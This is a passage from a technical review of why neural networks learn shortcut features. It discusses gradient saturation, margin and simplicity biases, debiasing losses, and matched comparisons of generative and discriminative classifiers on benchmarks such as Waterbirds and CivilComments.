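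The accounts of what goes wrong under cross-entropy are also more alike than they seem. Soudry and colleagues use fading gradients to explain why training moves towards the maximum-margin solution. Late in training, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−m). If two examples have margins of 5 and 10, the less confident one contributes about 150 times as much. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually, the examples with the smallest margins alone determine the solution.

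Saturation on confident examples is therefore part of how gradient descent finds the maximum margin. The rate at which the loss flattens also matters. Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work in which gradient descent did not reach the same solution with losses that flatten more slowly, as a power of m rather than exponentially.

The two explanations differ mainly on whether longer training would help. A model should improve with enough time if saturation merely delays learning of the core feature, but not if the maximum-margin solution itself relies on the shortcut. Either can be true, depending on the scale of the features, the number of exceptions and the amount of noise in the dataset.

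The theory also may not describe the experiments on photographs and comments well, since they used Adam or a close variant. When Soudry and colleagues trained a small linear model with Adam for 2 million passes, it did not approach the solution that gradient descent finds. But Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam has a similar bias towards large margins.

### The pull of simple solutions

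Other researchers think the optimiser favours whichever feature allows the simplest rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. The boundary needs one piece if positive examples lie to the right and negative ones to the left, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

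Their networks received one simple feature and many banded ones, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. Shuffling a feature's values between examples showed whether a network used it. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, whereas shuffling all the banded ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Without the simple feature, the same type of network learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy.

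They found the same pattern in images made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the photograph was the only useful cue.

The networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less predictive. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict only 95% of labels, while the banded features could predict all of them. The networks scored about 95% on test data and fell to 50% when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature. The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the examples the simple feature got wrong, but in a way that didn't carry over to new examples, much like the linear model in Puli and colleagues' task.

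These results count against the maximum-margin account. The networks learned a boundary closer to the examples than one that used all the features would have been. But the results don't refute the account, because the theory for networks concerns margins relative to the size of the parameters, which need not match the distances between examples and the boundary.

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer learns a simple feature and almost ignores a three-band feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the key step of the proof, every example pushes the weights on the simple feature in the same direction. Different examples push the weights on the three-band feature in different directions, and these pushes largely cancel out. The simple feature would therefore grow faster even if no gradient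 had faded.

But the theorem covers only the start of training. As Puli and colleagues object, learning the simple feature first doesn't explain why the network never learns the better one later. Saturation could explain this. The proof uses the hinge loss, so the network learns nothing more from an example once the simple feature has pushed that example past a margin of 1. Simplicity would then determine which feature the network learns first, and saturation would stop it from learning the others. But simplicity can't explain the linear task, where the shortcut and the core feature are equally simple and differ in scale and reliability.

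Şirin and colleagues looked for the same bias in ordinary images. They split each image into patterns ranging from gradual changes, such as shading, to fine detail. On tasks that depend on texture, such as identifying types of ground or tissue, networks relied mainly on the gradual patterns even though the fine detail was more informative. Removing the four most gradual components from ground photographs raised average accuracy from 69.0% to 76.8% across six training settings. The improvement appeared on ordinary test images, so the networks had been relying on a worse predictor even where the data hadn't changed. The researchers attribute this to both simplicity and gradient starvation, but they didn't vary the loss, so their experiments can't separate the two.

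### Simple solutions without gradients

Şirin and colleagues also cite evidence that the preference for simple solutions doesn't require gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks with several methods that never compute a gradient. The crudest, "guess and check", redraws all the parameters at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. Networks found this way generalised much like those trained by gradient descent.

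Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that good solutions occupy far more of the space of possible parameters than bad ones, so almost any search will find a good one first. They estimated that, in an example from Shah and colleagues, the simple solution takes up about a million times as much space as the complex one. If so, a network could learn a simple shortcut instead of a complex solution even without fading gradients or a pull towards a large margin.

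The evidence for this is limited to small problems, because guessing millions of parameters at random is hopeless. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that researchers have verified the prediction about random guessing on small variants of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, and proves that the volume hypothesis holds when the network is deep enough relative to its width but fails when it is wide enough relative to its depth. In the wide case, gradient descent generalises well but random guessing does not. Gradients matter in some networks, so the volume hypothesis can't be the whole explanation.

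### An experiment to separate the accounts

The easiest test would use the linear task with 300 numbers. Researchers could compute the maximum-margin solution directly with a standard solver, without gradient descent, and score it on the test data. If it also scores below 40%, the preferred solution is to blame. If it scores close to 100%, the trained model had not reached that solution, and slow learning is the better explanation.

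A more general test would start a linear model at the right answer, with a weight of 10 on the core feature and zero on everything else. Every example would then have a margin of 10 and a gradient of about 0.00005. On the saturation account, the model should stay almost where it is, because a gradient that small would prevent it from learning the shortcut, just as lost gradient would otherwise have prevented it from learning the core feature. On the maximum-margin account, the model should drift towards the shortcut whenever the maximum-margin solution favours it, since Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction the weights converge to doesn't depend on where they start. The drift would be extremely slow under plain gradient descent, but rescaling the gradient to keep the steps large would reveal it sooner.

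Testing the simplicity account requires a shortcut and a core feature that have the same scale and predict the training labels equally well, but differ in complexity. Researchers could train many small networks on such data by gradient descent and find others by guess and check. If both sets of networks rely on the simple feature equally often, neither fading gradients nor margin maximisation is needed to explain the preference. If the guessed networks use the complex feature more often, gradient descent is adding a bias. Researchers could then repeat the training with losses that flatten at different rates to measure how much of that bias comes from saturation.

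## The argument that saturation helps when counterexamples are present

Fading gradients may also help a model learn the core feature. An example that contradicts the shortcut keeps a large gradient while the model gets it wrong, so once the gradients of the easy examples have shrunk, the counterexamples have most of the influence on training. On this view, the harm comes when the data has no counterexamples or the model memorises the few there are.

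Suppose the shortcut picks the right one of two answers on 90 examples in a batch of 100. At the start, every example has a gradient of 0.5, so the gradients total 45 in favor of the shortcut and 5 against it. If the model becomes 99% confident in the shortcut, the total in favor falls to 0.9 and the total against rises to 9.9. With a loss that never flattened, the 90 examples would always outweigh the other 10, and the model would rely on the shortcut more and more.

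The two forces balance when the model is 90% confident in the shortcut, which is how often the shortcut works. A core feature that favours the right answer on every example still has a gradient at that point, because both groups push its weight in the same direction. Each group contributes 9, so the average is 0.18 per example. If the shortcut works on a fraction r of the examples, the average is 2r(1 − r). It falls to about 0.02 at r = 0.99, and to zero if the shortcut never fails.

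Networks seem to learn the counterexamples late. In image experiments, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, found that the loss on minority examples rose at first and began to fall only when the loss on majority examples was near zero. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that high learning rates make networks more robust to shortcuts. Their analysis suggests that this is due to confident mistakes on minority examples, which have the largest gradients.

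### Shortcut saturation in small transformers

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) makes the most direct case that saturation is useful. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and predict whether their sum is odd or even. In a fraction r of the 16,384 training examples, the largest number was odd exactly when the sum was odd, so the models could use the largest number as a shortcut. In a second task, the shortcut was the first number instead.

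The networks had one or two layers, each with one or two attention heads. Chou and Hoang trained every combination 30 times, for 15,000 passes through the data. A run succeeded if, at any recorded point, the network correctly classified all 2,048 test examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| Network | Largest number, r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | First number, r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
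|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 7 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 3 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10 | 27 | 53 | 0 | 53 | 67 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 43 | 77 | 0 | 67 | 77 |

The two-layer networks did better as the data became more imbalanced. At r = 0.9, nearly all the one-layer networks stayed trapped, with almost perfect accuracy on majority examples and almost zero on counterexamples.

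Chou and Hoang then changed the task to predicting the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. With three possible answers, a shortcut that carries no information is right a third of the time.

| Network | Largest number, r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.50 | First number, r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 27 | 7 | 50 | 23 | 37 | 37 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 | 0 | 7 |
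| 2 layers, 1 head | 10 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 27 | 3 | 17 | 93 | 0 | 90 |

Two-layer networks again did worst when the shortcut was uninformative. But extra depth did not always help, since the best network on the largest-number task had one layer and one head. On an easier version of the odd-or-even task, with numbers from 0 to 10, networks with two layers and two heads succeeded in all ten runs at every setting, so imbalance was unnecessary there.

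With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 largest networks succeeded on the original task at r = 0.9, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

To explain why imbalance helps, Chou and Hoang compared the gradients from counterexamples and from shortcut-consistent examples at the end of training. At r = 0.9, the counterexamples' gradient was 8.8 times as large in the smallest networks and 16.8 times as large in those with two layers and two heads. They argue that the shortcut saturates, which amplifies the counterexamples' influence until a capable network reorganises itself.

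However, they measured these gradients on two test sets of equal size, whereas the training data contained nine times as many majority examples, so the two forces cancel at a ratio of 9. At r = 0.7 they cancel at 2.3, and the smallest networks' ratio was 2.4. The trapped networks were therefore at a standstill, with no surplus force from the counterexamples. The ratio of 16.8 is above the balance point, but it varied widely between runs, and most of those networks had already succeeded before the measurement.

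The results with three answers are even harder to explain by saturation. At r = 0.15, the shortcut mostly rules out one answer and leaves two that are about equally likely. A network that used only the shortcut could give the right answer a probability of about 0.43 on most examples, so the gradients from those examples would stay large. Yet 93% of the largest networks succeeded on the first-number task.

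The shortcut may help because it teaches part of the task. A network has to learn which numbers are odd both to use the largest number and to classify the sum. Chou and Hoang scored how well the attention heads encoded which numbers are odd, on a scale with a maximum of 0.87. In the largest networks at r = 0.9, the score was already 0.80 when reliance on the shortcut peaked, compared with 0.29 at r = 0.5. They acknowledge that their analyses are correlational, and the study is better evidence that imbalance can help than that saturation is the reason.

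### Focal loss

Other researchers reduce the influence of easy examples on purpose. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, wanted to find objects in photographs by checking about 100,000 locations in each, almost all of them background. Their complaint about cross-entropy is the reverse of Lewis and Fan's. It flattens too slowly, so a vast number of easy examples can drown out the hard ones. Focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks with confidence:

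L = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 2, focal loss at p = 0.9 is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy. Suppose 100,000 background locations have p = 0.99 and ten objects have p = 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the logit gradients have a total magnitude of 1,000 for the background and 9 for the objects. Under focal loss, the totals are about 0.3 and 11.

Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) applied focal loss to natural language inference in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*. They trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, where word overlap is misleading. By their count, MultiNLI contains only about 250 counterexamples to the overlap shortcut. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on HANS. Raising γ from 0 to 5 increased HANS accuracy from 52.2% to 59.5%, but lowered accuracy on MultiNLI's hard questions from 76.1% to 74.4%.

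With 1,000 HANS examples added to the training data, cross-entropy reached 94.2% and focal loss only 67.6%. Focal loss also shrinks the gradients of counterexamples as the model starts to get them right, which may be why it learned so much less from them. If so, faster saturation hurt learning in the condition where it should have helped.

### Product-of-experts debiasing

A more targeted method reduces the gradient only where a known shortcut already gives the answer. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed it at about the same time. They first train a biased model that can use only the shortcut. They then freeze it and train the main model on the product of the two models' probabilities:

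p̂(k) = p(k) b(k) / Σ_j p(j) b(j)

Here p comes from the main model and b from the biased one. The loss is −log p̂ for the right answer, and its gradient on the main model's logit is p̂ − 1. Suppose the main model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If the biased model gives the right one a probability of 0.99, so does the product, and the gradient has a magnitude of only 0.01. If the biased model gives it 0.01, the magnitude is 0.99. The shortcut saturates the loss before the main model has learned it, so learning it too would reduce the loss very little. At test time, the main model is used alone.

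He et al. tested this by adding a marker to SNLI hypotheses that revealed the label in some training examples but was random in the test set. When the marker revealed 90% of the training labels, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while debiased models lost at most about 5.

Clark and colleagues tested on AdversarialSQuAD, so their results can be compared with GQA's. Their biased model chose sentences that shared words with the question. Training with the product raised the F1 of a version of BiDAF from 42.5 to 47.2 on AddSent and from 53.9 to 57.7 on AddOneSent, close to GQA's 47.3 and 57.8. A variant that learns how far to trust the biased model reached 51.8 and 60.7, although its F1 on ordinary questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9. Their approach had two advantages that GQA lacked. They tuned the variant on the test data, and they designed the biased model around how the distractor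 sentences were made.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak learner that picks up whatever shortcuts the data contain, so nobody has to design a biased model by hand.

### Training on a model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, find likely counterexamples by looking for errors. They train an ordinary model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set E, and train a second model with extra weight λ on those examples:

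L = λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ_i + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is the cross-entropy on example i. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, and the average gain over four datasets was 16.2 points. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the error set.

Training of the first model has to stop early, because a model that has memorised the training set makes no errors there to collect. Choosing when to stop requires some validation examples with group labels. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 40.6%.

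Nam and colleagues train both models at once. If L_B and L_D are the biased and main models' losses on an example, its weight in the main model's training is

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

so an example counts most when the biased model finds it much harder than the main model does. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 99.5% of training images, accuracy on images without this correlation rose from 35.3% to 63.4%.

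To make the first model biased, they change its loss to (1 − p^q)/q, which multiplies cross-entropy's gradient by p^q. With q = 0.5, a counterexample at p = 0.01 has a gradient of size 0.099 instead of 0.99, about the same as an easy example at p = 0.9. This gives easy examples more relative influence, which is used here to strengthen a shortcut.

This seems to count against Lewis and Fan, who want models to learn more from easy examples, but they also change what the model has to predict. All of these methods would reduce the influence of the James Bond question, whereas GQA would still have to predict the words about the producer's denial. Clark and colleagues concede that their method effectively shrinks the training set, and say that an ideal approach would make the model solve the easy examples by other means, which is very close to what Lewis and Fan were attempting.

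Errors also identify counterexamples only imperfectly. As *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* explains, mislabelled examples also keep their gradients until the model fits them, so they can receive the extra weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) says that a single score based on an example's loss cannot measure the shortcut and the core feature separately.

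### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

Pretrained models can sometimes use counterexamples without any reweighting. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 examples, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis does not follow. After training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 62.5% on HANS and the largest RoBERTa model scored 77.1%, while BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%.

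To check where this ability came from, Tu and colleagues removed the examples that most strongly contradicted the overlap shortcut. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop. Pretraining had helped the models generalise from counterexamples, but they still needed counterexamples to learn from.

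The timing fits the view that counterexamples dominate training once the easy examples saturate. BERT's accuracy on ordinary questions levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on the minority examples took more than 15 passes to approach zero.

A few hundred counterexamples are not always enough, though. Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to recognise paraphrases, contains 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. None of the pretrained models trained on it scored above 43% on a test made of such pairs. These sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, and even models trained directly on nearly 12,000 of them had difficulty reaching 90%.

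### When counterexamples are missing or memorised

GQA's biased subsets contain no training counterexamples by construction, so reweighting has no examples to upweight. A biased model that picks the only date in the passage is always right, so Just Train Twice would find no errors, and product-of-experts training would leave the main model with no gradient. When He et al. used a marker that revealed every training label, all of their models could only guess on the test, and they concluded that such cases need more data. Lewis and Fan's results suggest that the questions already in the data can provide the missing signal, at least for GQA.

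Very rare counterexamples may be little better than none. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained on enough data to learn the core rule if there were no shortcut. If the counterexamples' share of the data shrinks towards zero fast enough as the inputs grow longer, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the counterexamples.

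Memorisation can stop a model from learning the core feature even when counterexamples are fairly common. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied a linear task much like Puli and colleagues', with a shortcut that works on 90% of the training examples. Without noise, the model learned the shortcut first, then switched to the core feature to fit the counterexamples. When there was noise, it memorised the counterexamples instead and never switched to the core feature. Bayat and colleagues proved both outcomes for large training sets, under conditions on the noise and the strength of the shortcut.

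Pezeshki had earlier led the work on gradient starvation, which attributed the problem to the model's confidence in the dominant feature. In this paper, the decisive drop in gradient is on the minority examples. While the model still gets them wrong, saturation on the majority gives them more influence on training. Once the model has memorised them, they saturate too, and nothing pushes it towards the core feature.

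The remedy that Bayat and colleagues propose is to judge each example by a model that has not trained on it. If h(k) is that model's adjusted probability for answer k, the training loss is

L = −log softmax(z + log h)_a

This has the same form as product-of-experts training, but h comes from a model that never saw the example's label, so memorisation cannot make an exception look like an ordinary example. Without group labels for training or tuning, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, but only from 67.2% to 68.1% on CivilComments.

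Which side is right therefore depends largely on the training data. Lewis and Fan's case is strongest when the shortcut never fails in training. Learning less from easy examples makes more sense when there are enough varied counterexamples that learning the core feature is easier than memorising them. The number needed depends on the model and the task, as the contrast between HANS and the Quora pairs shows.

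## Matched comparisons of generative and discriminative classifiers

GQA's lead on the biased SQuAD subsets could have come from its architecture or pretraining as easily as from its loss. Li and colleagues came much closer to isolating the loss's effect by training generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on the same five benchmarks. On one benchmark, they changed only what the network had to predict. The generative classifiers were more robust on all five, although a later study of one of these datasets found the opposite.

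### How a generator becomes a classifier

For images, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Training mixes random noise ε into a photograph x, in an amount that depends on a randomly chosen step t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

When ᾱ_t is near 1, the photograph is almost clean, and when it is near 0, almost nothing but noise is left. The network receives the noisy photograph and the label y, and tries to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

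loss = ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖²

The label helps because a network that receives the label "waterbird" can guess better which smudges belong to a bill and which are noise.

To classify a new photograph, Li and colleagues add noise to it 100 times, run the network on each noisy copy with each label, and choose the label with the smallest average error. They use this average in place of −log p(x | y), which a diffusion model can't compute exactly in a single pass. With two labels, classifying one photograph takes 200 runs of the network.

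This loss has no softmax. Its gradient with respect to the network's prediction is proportional to the remaining error, and some error always remains because the noise has destroyed part of the picture. The background still affects the choice of label. If a photograph shows a waterbird in a forest, the label "landbird" may help the network predict the trees, while "waterbird" helps it predict the bird. The classifier chooses whichever label gives the smaller total error.

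For text, the generative classifier is a small language model. Such models usually begin each text with a special start token. Li and colleagues replace it with a token for the label, so the model predicts every word from the label and the words before it:

log p(x | y) = Σ_i log p(x_i | y, earlier words)

The model then scores a new comment twice, once after the "toxic" token and once after the "non-toxic" token, and predicts the label with the lower loss. This is much like GQA's question decoder, but without a passage or discriminative fine-tuning.

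### Five benchmarks, without knowledge of the shortcut

The shortcut is the background in Waterbirds, the person's gender in CelebA, and mentions of demographic groups in CivilComments. In the Waterbirds training set, Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of each type of bird on the matching background. The fourth benchmark, Camelyon, consists of microscope images of tissue. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another, so a model that has learned how particular hospitals stain their slides may fail. In the fifth, FMoW, the model classifies the type of building or land use in a satellite image. The test images were taken later than the training images, and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst.

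Li and colleagues didn't use any information about the shortcuts to train or choose their models. They chose models by accuracy on validation data that resembled the training data, and they averaged this accuracy over the classes so that common labels didn't dominate.

The discriminative image classifiers were ResNets, a standard type of image network, in three sizes with four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. They were tuned more than the diffusion models, which used the default settings for image generation. The table also includes a discriminative classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, a method that requires no knowledge of the shortcut. "Shifted" accuracy means worst-group accuracy, except on Camelyon, where it means accuracy at the new hospital.

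| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy, standard | Ordinary accuracy, generative | Shifted accuracy, standard | Shifted accuracy, balanced classes | Shifted accuracy, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 26.1 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

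The generative classifier has the highest accuracy on shifted test data on every benchmark, and on three it is also more accurate on ordinary test data. Two methods that look for counterexamples did poorly without group labels for tuning. Learning from Failure scored below standard training on four of the five benchmarks, and Just Train Twice scored only 42.1% on CelebA.

The gain of 47 points on Waterbirds is far too large to be due to chance. But with only 4,795 training images, the discriminative networks also did poorly on ordinary test images. When Li and colleagues plotted accuracy under distribution shift against ordinary accuracy for many models, the generative classifier fell on the same trend as the discriminative ones on Waterbirds and FMoW. On these two benchmarks, it seems to have learned the whole task better from limited data, with its accuracy under shift rising roughly in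 line with its ordinary accuracy.

On CelebA and CivilComments, however, the generative classifiers had higher shifted accuracy than discriminative models with the same ordinary accuracy, a property called effective robustness. The same may be true on Camelyon, but the results there were noisy. Li and colleagues also found effective robustness on two object recognition datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30.

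On CelebA, however, balancing the classes worked about as well. The generative classifier's lead over balancing in worst-group accuracy is 0.5 points. *Mind the GAP*, a 2024 paper, lists 180 blond men in the test set, so if they are the worst group, the lead amounts to about one photograph. Balancing also gave higher ordinary accuracy, at 94.1%.

Class balance may matter on CivilComments too, because most comments are not toxic. A standard classifier learns to favour "non-toxic" when it is unsure, which lowers its accuracy on toxic comments. In *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes CivilComments, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. The generative text classifier gets a similar correction without any change to the training data, because comparing the two labels' losses directly amounts to giving the labels equal priors. Equal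 priors, which are unrelated to saturation, also provided most of the protection in Asael and colleagues' experiments on natural language inference.

### Model size and the image encoder

The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet has 26 million, so its advantage might come from size. Li and colleagues tested this by training larger ResNets. Going from 50 to 152 layers didn't help on Waterbirds or Camelyon. On FMoW, going from 50 to 101 layers helped, but going from 101 to 152 didn't. This makes size an unlikely explanation, but even a 152-layer ResNet is several times smaller than the diffusion model and has a different architecture. On CivilComments, the discriminative classifier is larger than the generative one, with 67 million parameters compared to 42 million.

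Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon, however, one generative classifier was clearly more accurate at the new hospital than another 5.5 times its size, which suggests that generative classifiers can overfit too.

The image classifiers were also not trained entirely from scratch. To save computation, the diffusion models work on a compressed version of each photograph, with 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. The encoder that does the compression had already learned from other images. Li and colleagues replaced it with principal component analysis, a simple statistical method that they fitted separately to small patches of each dataset's own images. The results were mixed:

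| Benchmark | Shifted accuracy, pretrained encoder | Shifted accuracy, simple encoder | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 61.7 | 32.2 |
| CelebA | 69.4 | 71.1 | 50.5 |
| Camelyon | 90.8 | 93.8 | 78.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the pretrained encoder gives no consistent advantage, since the simple one did better on two of the three datasets. That is fair for CelebA and Camelyon, but on Waterbirds, where the generative classifier has its biggest lead, the simple encoder scored 17.7 points lower than the pretrained one, losing more than a third of the gain over standard training. Pretraining on outside images may have helped there, or the simple encoder may have discarded details of the birds. Even without pretraining, the generative classifier still beat standard training by 29.5 points.

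### Gradients that don't fade

Li and colleagues explain their results much as Lewis and Fan did, saying that a generative model keeps learning from the majority examples after a discriminative one has stopped.

They checked this on CivilComments by measuring the size of each example's gradient,

‖∇_θ L(x_i, y_i)‖

and averaging it separately over majority and minority examples. The minority examples were toxic comments about Black people. Because the two classifiers had different architectures, Li and colleagues divided each one's figures by its average majority gradient after five passes through the data.

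The discriminative model's gradient on majority examples vanished quickly, while its gradient on minority examples started high and faded later. The generative model's gradient was about the same size on both groups and rose slightly during training.

The results for the discriminative classifier are good evidence that saturation happens in a real classifier. The majority examples lose their gradient first, as the theory predicts. The later decline on the minority examples is what Bayat and colleagues would expect if the model memorised them.

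The generative half is much weaker evidence, because large gradients can cancel out across examples, as they do for question words that GQA cannot predict. Suppose 100 comments begin with the same words, and the next word is "you" in 60 of them and "they" in 40. When the model makes the best possible prediction, giving "you" a probability of 0.6, each of the 60 comments pushes the logit for "you" up by 0.4, and each of the 40 pushes it down by 0.6. Both totals are 24, so the model doesn't change. But the average size of the individual gradients is 0.48, almost as large as the 0.5 it was before training, when the model gave both words a probability of 0.5. Li and colleagues themselves note that the gradient for a single example never falls to zero, because the model could always make that one text more likely.

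If the gradients were averaged over each group before their size was measured, these opposing pushes could cancel. Even then, we couldn't tell whether the remaining gradient concerns toxicity or only the general style of online comments. As with GQA, the generative loss includes the discriminative loss, which saturates once the text makes the right label much more likely than the other. The large gradients that remain come from the rest of the loss, which measures how well the model predicts the text without the label. Training on that part can still improve how the model represents each class, but the size of the gradient doesn't show whether it does.

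The measurement also shows only a correlation. The generative model had larger gradients and higher worst-group accuracy, but it differed from the discriminative model in other ways that could explain its accuracy.

### Predicting the words is not enough

In their most informative experiment, Li and colleagues trained language models with the same architecture and number of parameters on CivilComments, each with one of three losses.

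In the first version, the label token comes after the comment and the loss scores only that token. This is ordinary discriminative training, p(y | x). Worst-group accuracy was 35.7%.

In the second, the label token is still at the end, but the loss also scores every word of the comment. The model therefore learns p(x) as well as p(y | x). It predicts as many words as a generative classifier does, with the same parameters that it uses for the label. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, so scoring the words made no difference.

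The third version moves the label token to the front, and the model has to predict the words from it. Worst-group accuracy rose to 61.4%.

The second result is a problem for the simplest form of the saturation argument, which holds that a model needs only a steady supply of gradient to keep learning useful features. If that were true, predicting every word should have helped wherever the label stood. By Li and colleagues' reasoning, the gradients on individual comments should have stayed large in the second version too, although they measured gradients only for a discriminative and a generative classifier. When the label comes last, the model can learn a great deal about comments in general from predicting the words, but nothing in those predictions connects the words to toxicity. Only the label token does that, and its loss can still saturate once a shortcut makes the label likely.

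The ablation also qualifies Lewis and Fan's point that questions contain more information than answers. It suggests that the extra information helps only if the model has to predict it from the answer. GQA does that, so the result supports its design but undermines part of the explanation for it. A model trained to predict each question from the passage, and then the answer from the passage and question, would have to predict just as many words but might gain nothing.

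The position of the label may matter so much because, as Lewis and Fan proposed, a generative classifier keeps learning how each word is connected to the label even after the answer is obvious. Another possibility is that a generative classifier combines its evidence differently. Suppose that, given the same preceding words, a demographic term is four times as common in toxic comments as in other comments. A well-trained generative model adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the score for "toxic" when the term appears. Further training doesn't increase that number, since it reflects how often the term really occurs. A discriminative model has no such limit and can keep increasing the term's weight for as long as that lowers the loss. This second explanation would apply even to a loss that never flattened, and the ablation doesn't distinguish it from the first.

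Much of the 26-point gain in worst-group accuracy makes up for a poor discriminative baseline. The discriminative version scored 35.7%, while the standard encoder in the main comparison, which reads the comment in both directions, scored 53.3%. Ordinary accuracy also fell from 91.4% to 79.8% as worst-group accuracy rose. The generative classifier might have called more comments toxic, which would raise accuracy on toxic comments and lower it on the others.

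### The opposite result on the same comments

*Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) also compared these approaches on CivilComments. Its largest models trained from scratch had 12 layers and about 120 million parameters. The table shows their results beside those of Li and colleagues. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| What the loss scores | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
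|---|---|---|
| Label only (encoder) | 90.6 / 53.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 |
| Words, then label | 91.7 / 35.4 | 92.1 / 54.0 |
| Words given the label | 79.8 / 61.4 | 90.0 / 36.7 |

Li and colleagues gained 26 points by putting the label first, but Kasa and colleagues lost 17 by doing the same. Kasa and colleagues' generative classifier also had lower worst-group accuracy than the encoder at every size they tried, including a pretrained one. They argue that a model of p(x | y) has to learn every regularity that goes with a label, including the shortcut.

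Their lowest score, however, has a different explanation. The smallest generative model had a worst-group accuracy of zero, which they describe as complete failure on the hardest group. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, and its weighted F1, an average over the labels that counts common ones more, was 0.833. A model would get the same scores by labelling every comment non-toxic, so this one hadn't learned the shortcut or anything else about toxicity.

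Li and colleagues' generative classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 79.8%, almost 9 points lower than a model would get by always answering "non-toxic". It must therefore have labelled many harmless comments as toxic.

The two studies may therefore disagree because their classifiers traded off missed toxic comments and false alarms differently. Li and colleagues chose models by accuracy averaged over the classes, which rewards finding toxic comments even with many false alarms. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which mostly rewards accuracy on non-toxic comments. The groups that standard models classify poorly tend to be toxic comments, such as those in *WILDS* that mention less common religions, where accuracy was 57.4%. A classifier that labels comments toxic more readily will do better on these groups whether or not it relies on a shortcut.

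Differences in training could matter too. Li and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings for their language models, while Kasa and colleagues used one learning rate for all their text models and trained each model once. A fair comparison would adjust each classifier's threshold until all of them had the same overall accuracy, and then compare their accuracy on their worst groups. Without that comparison, CivilComments provides little evidence for or against the generative loss.

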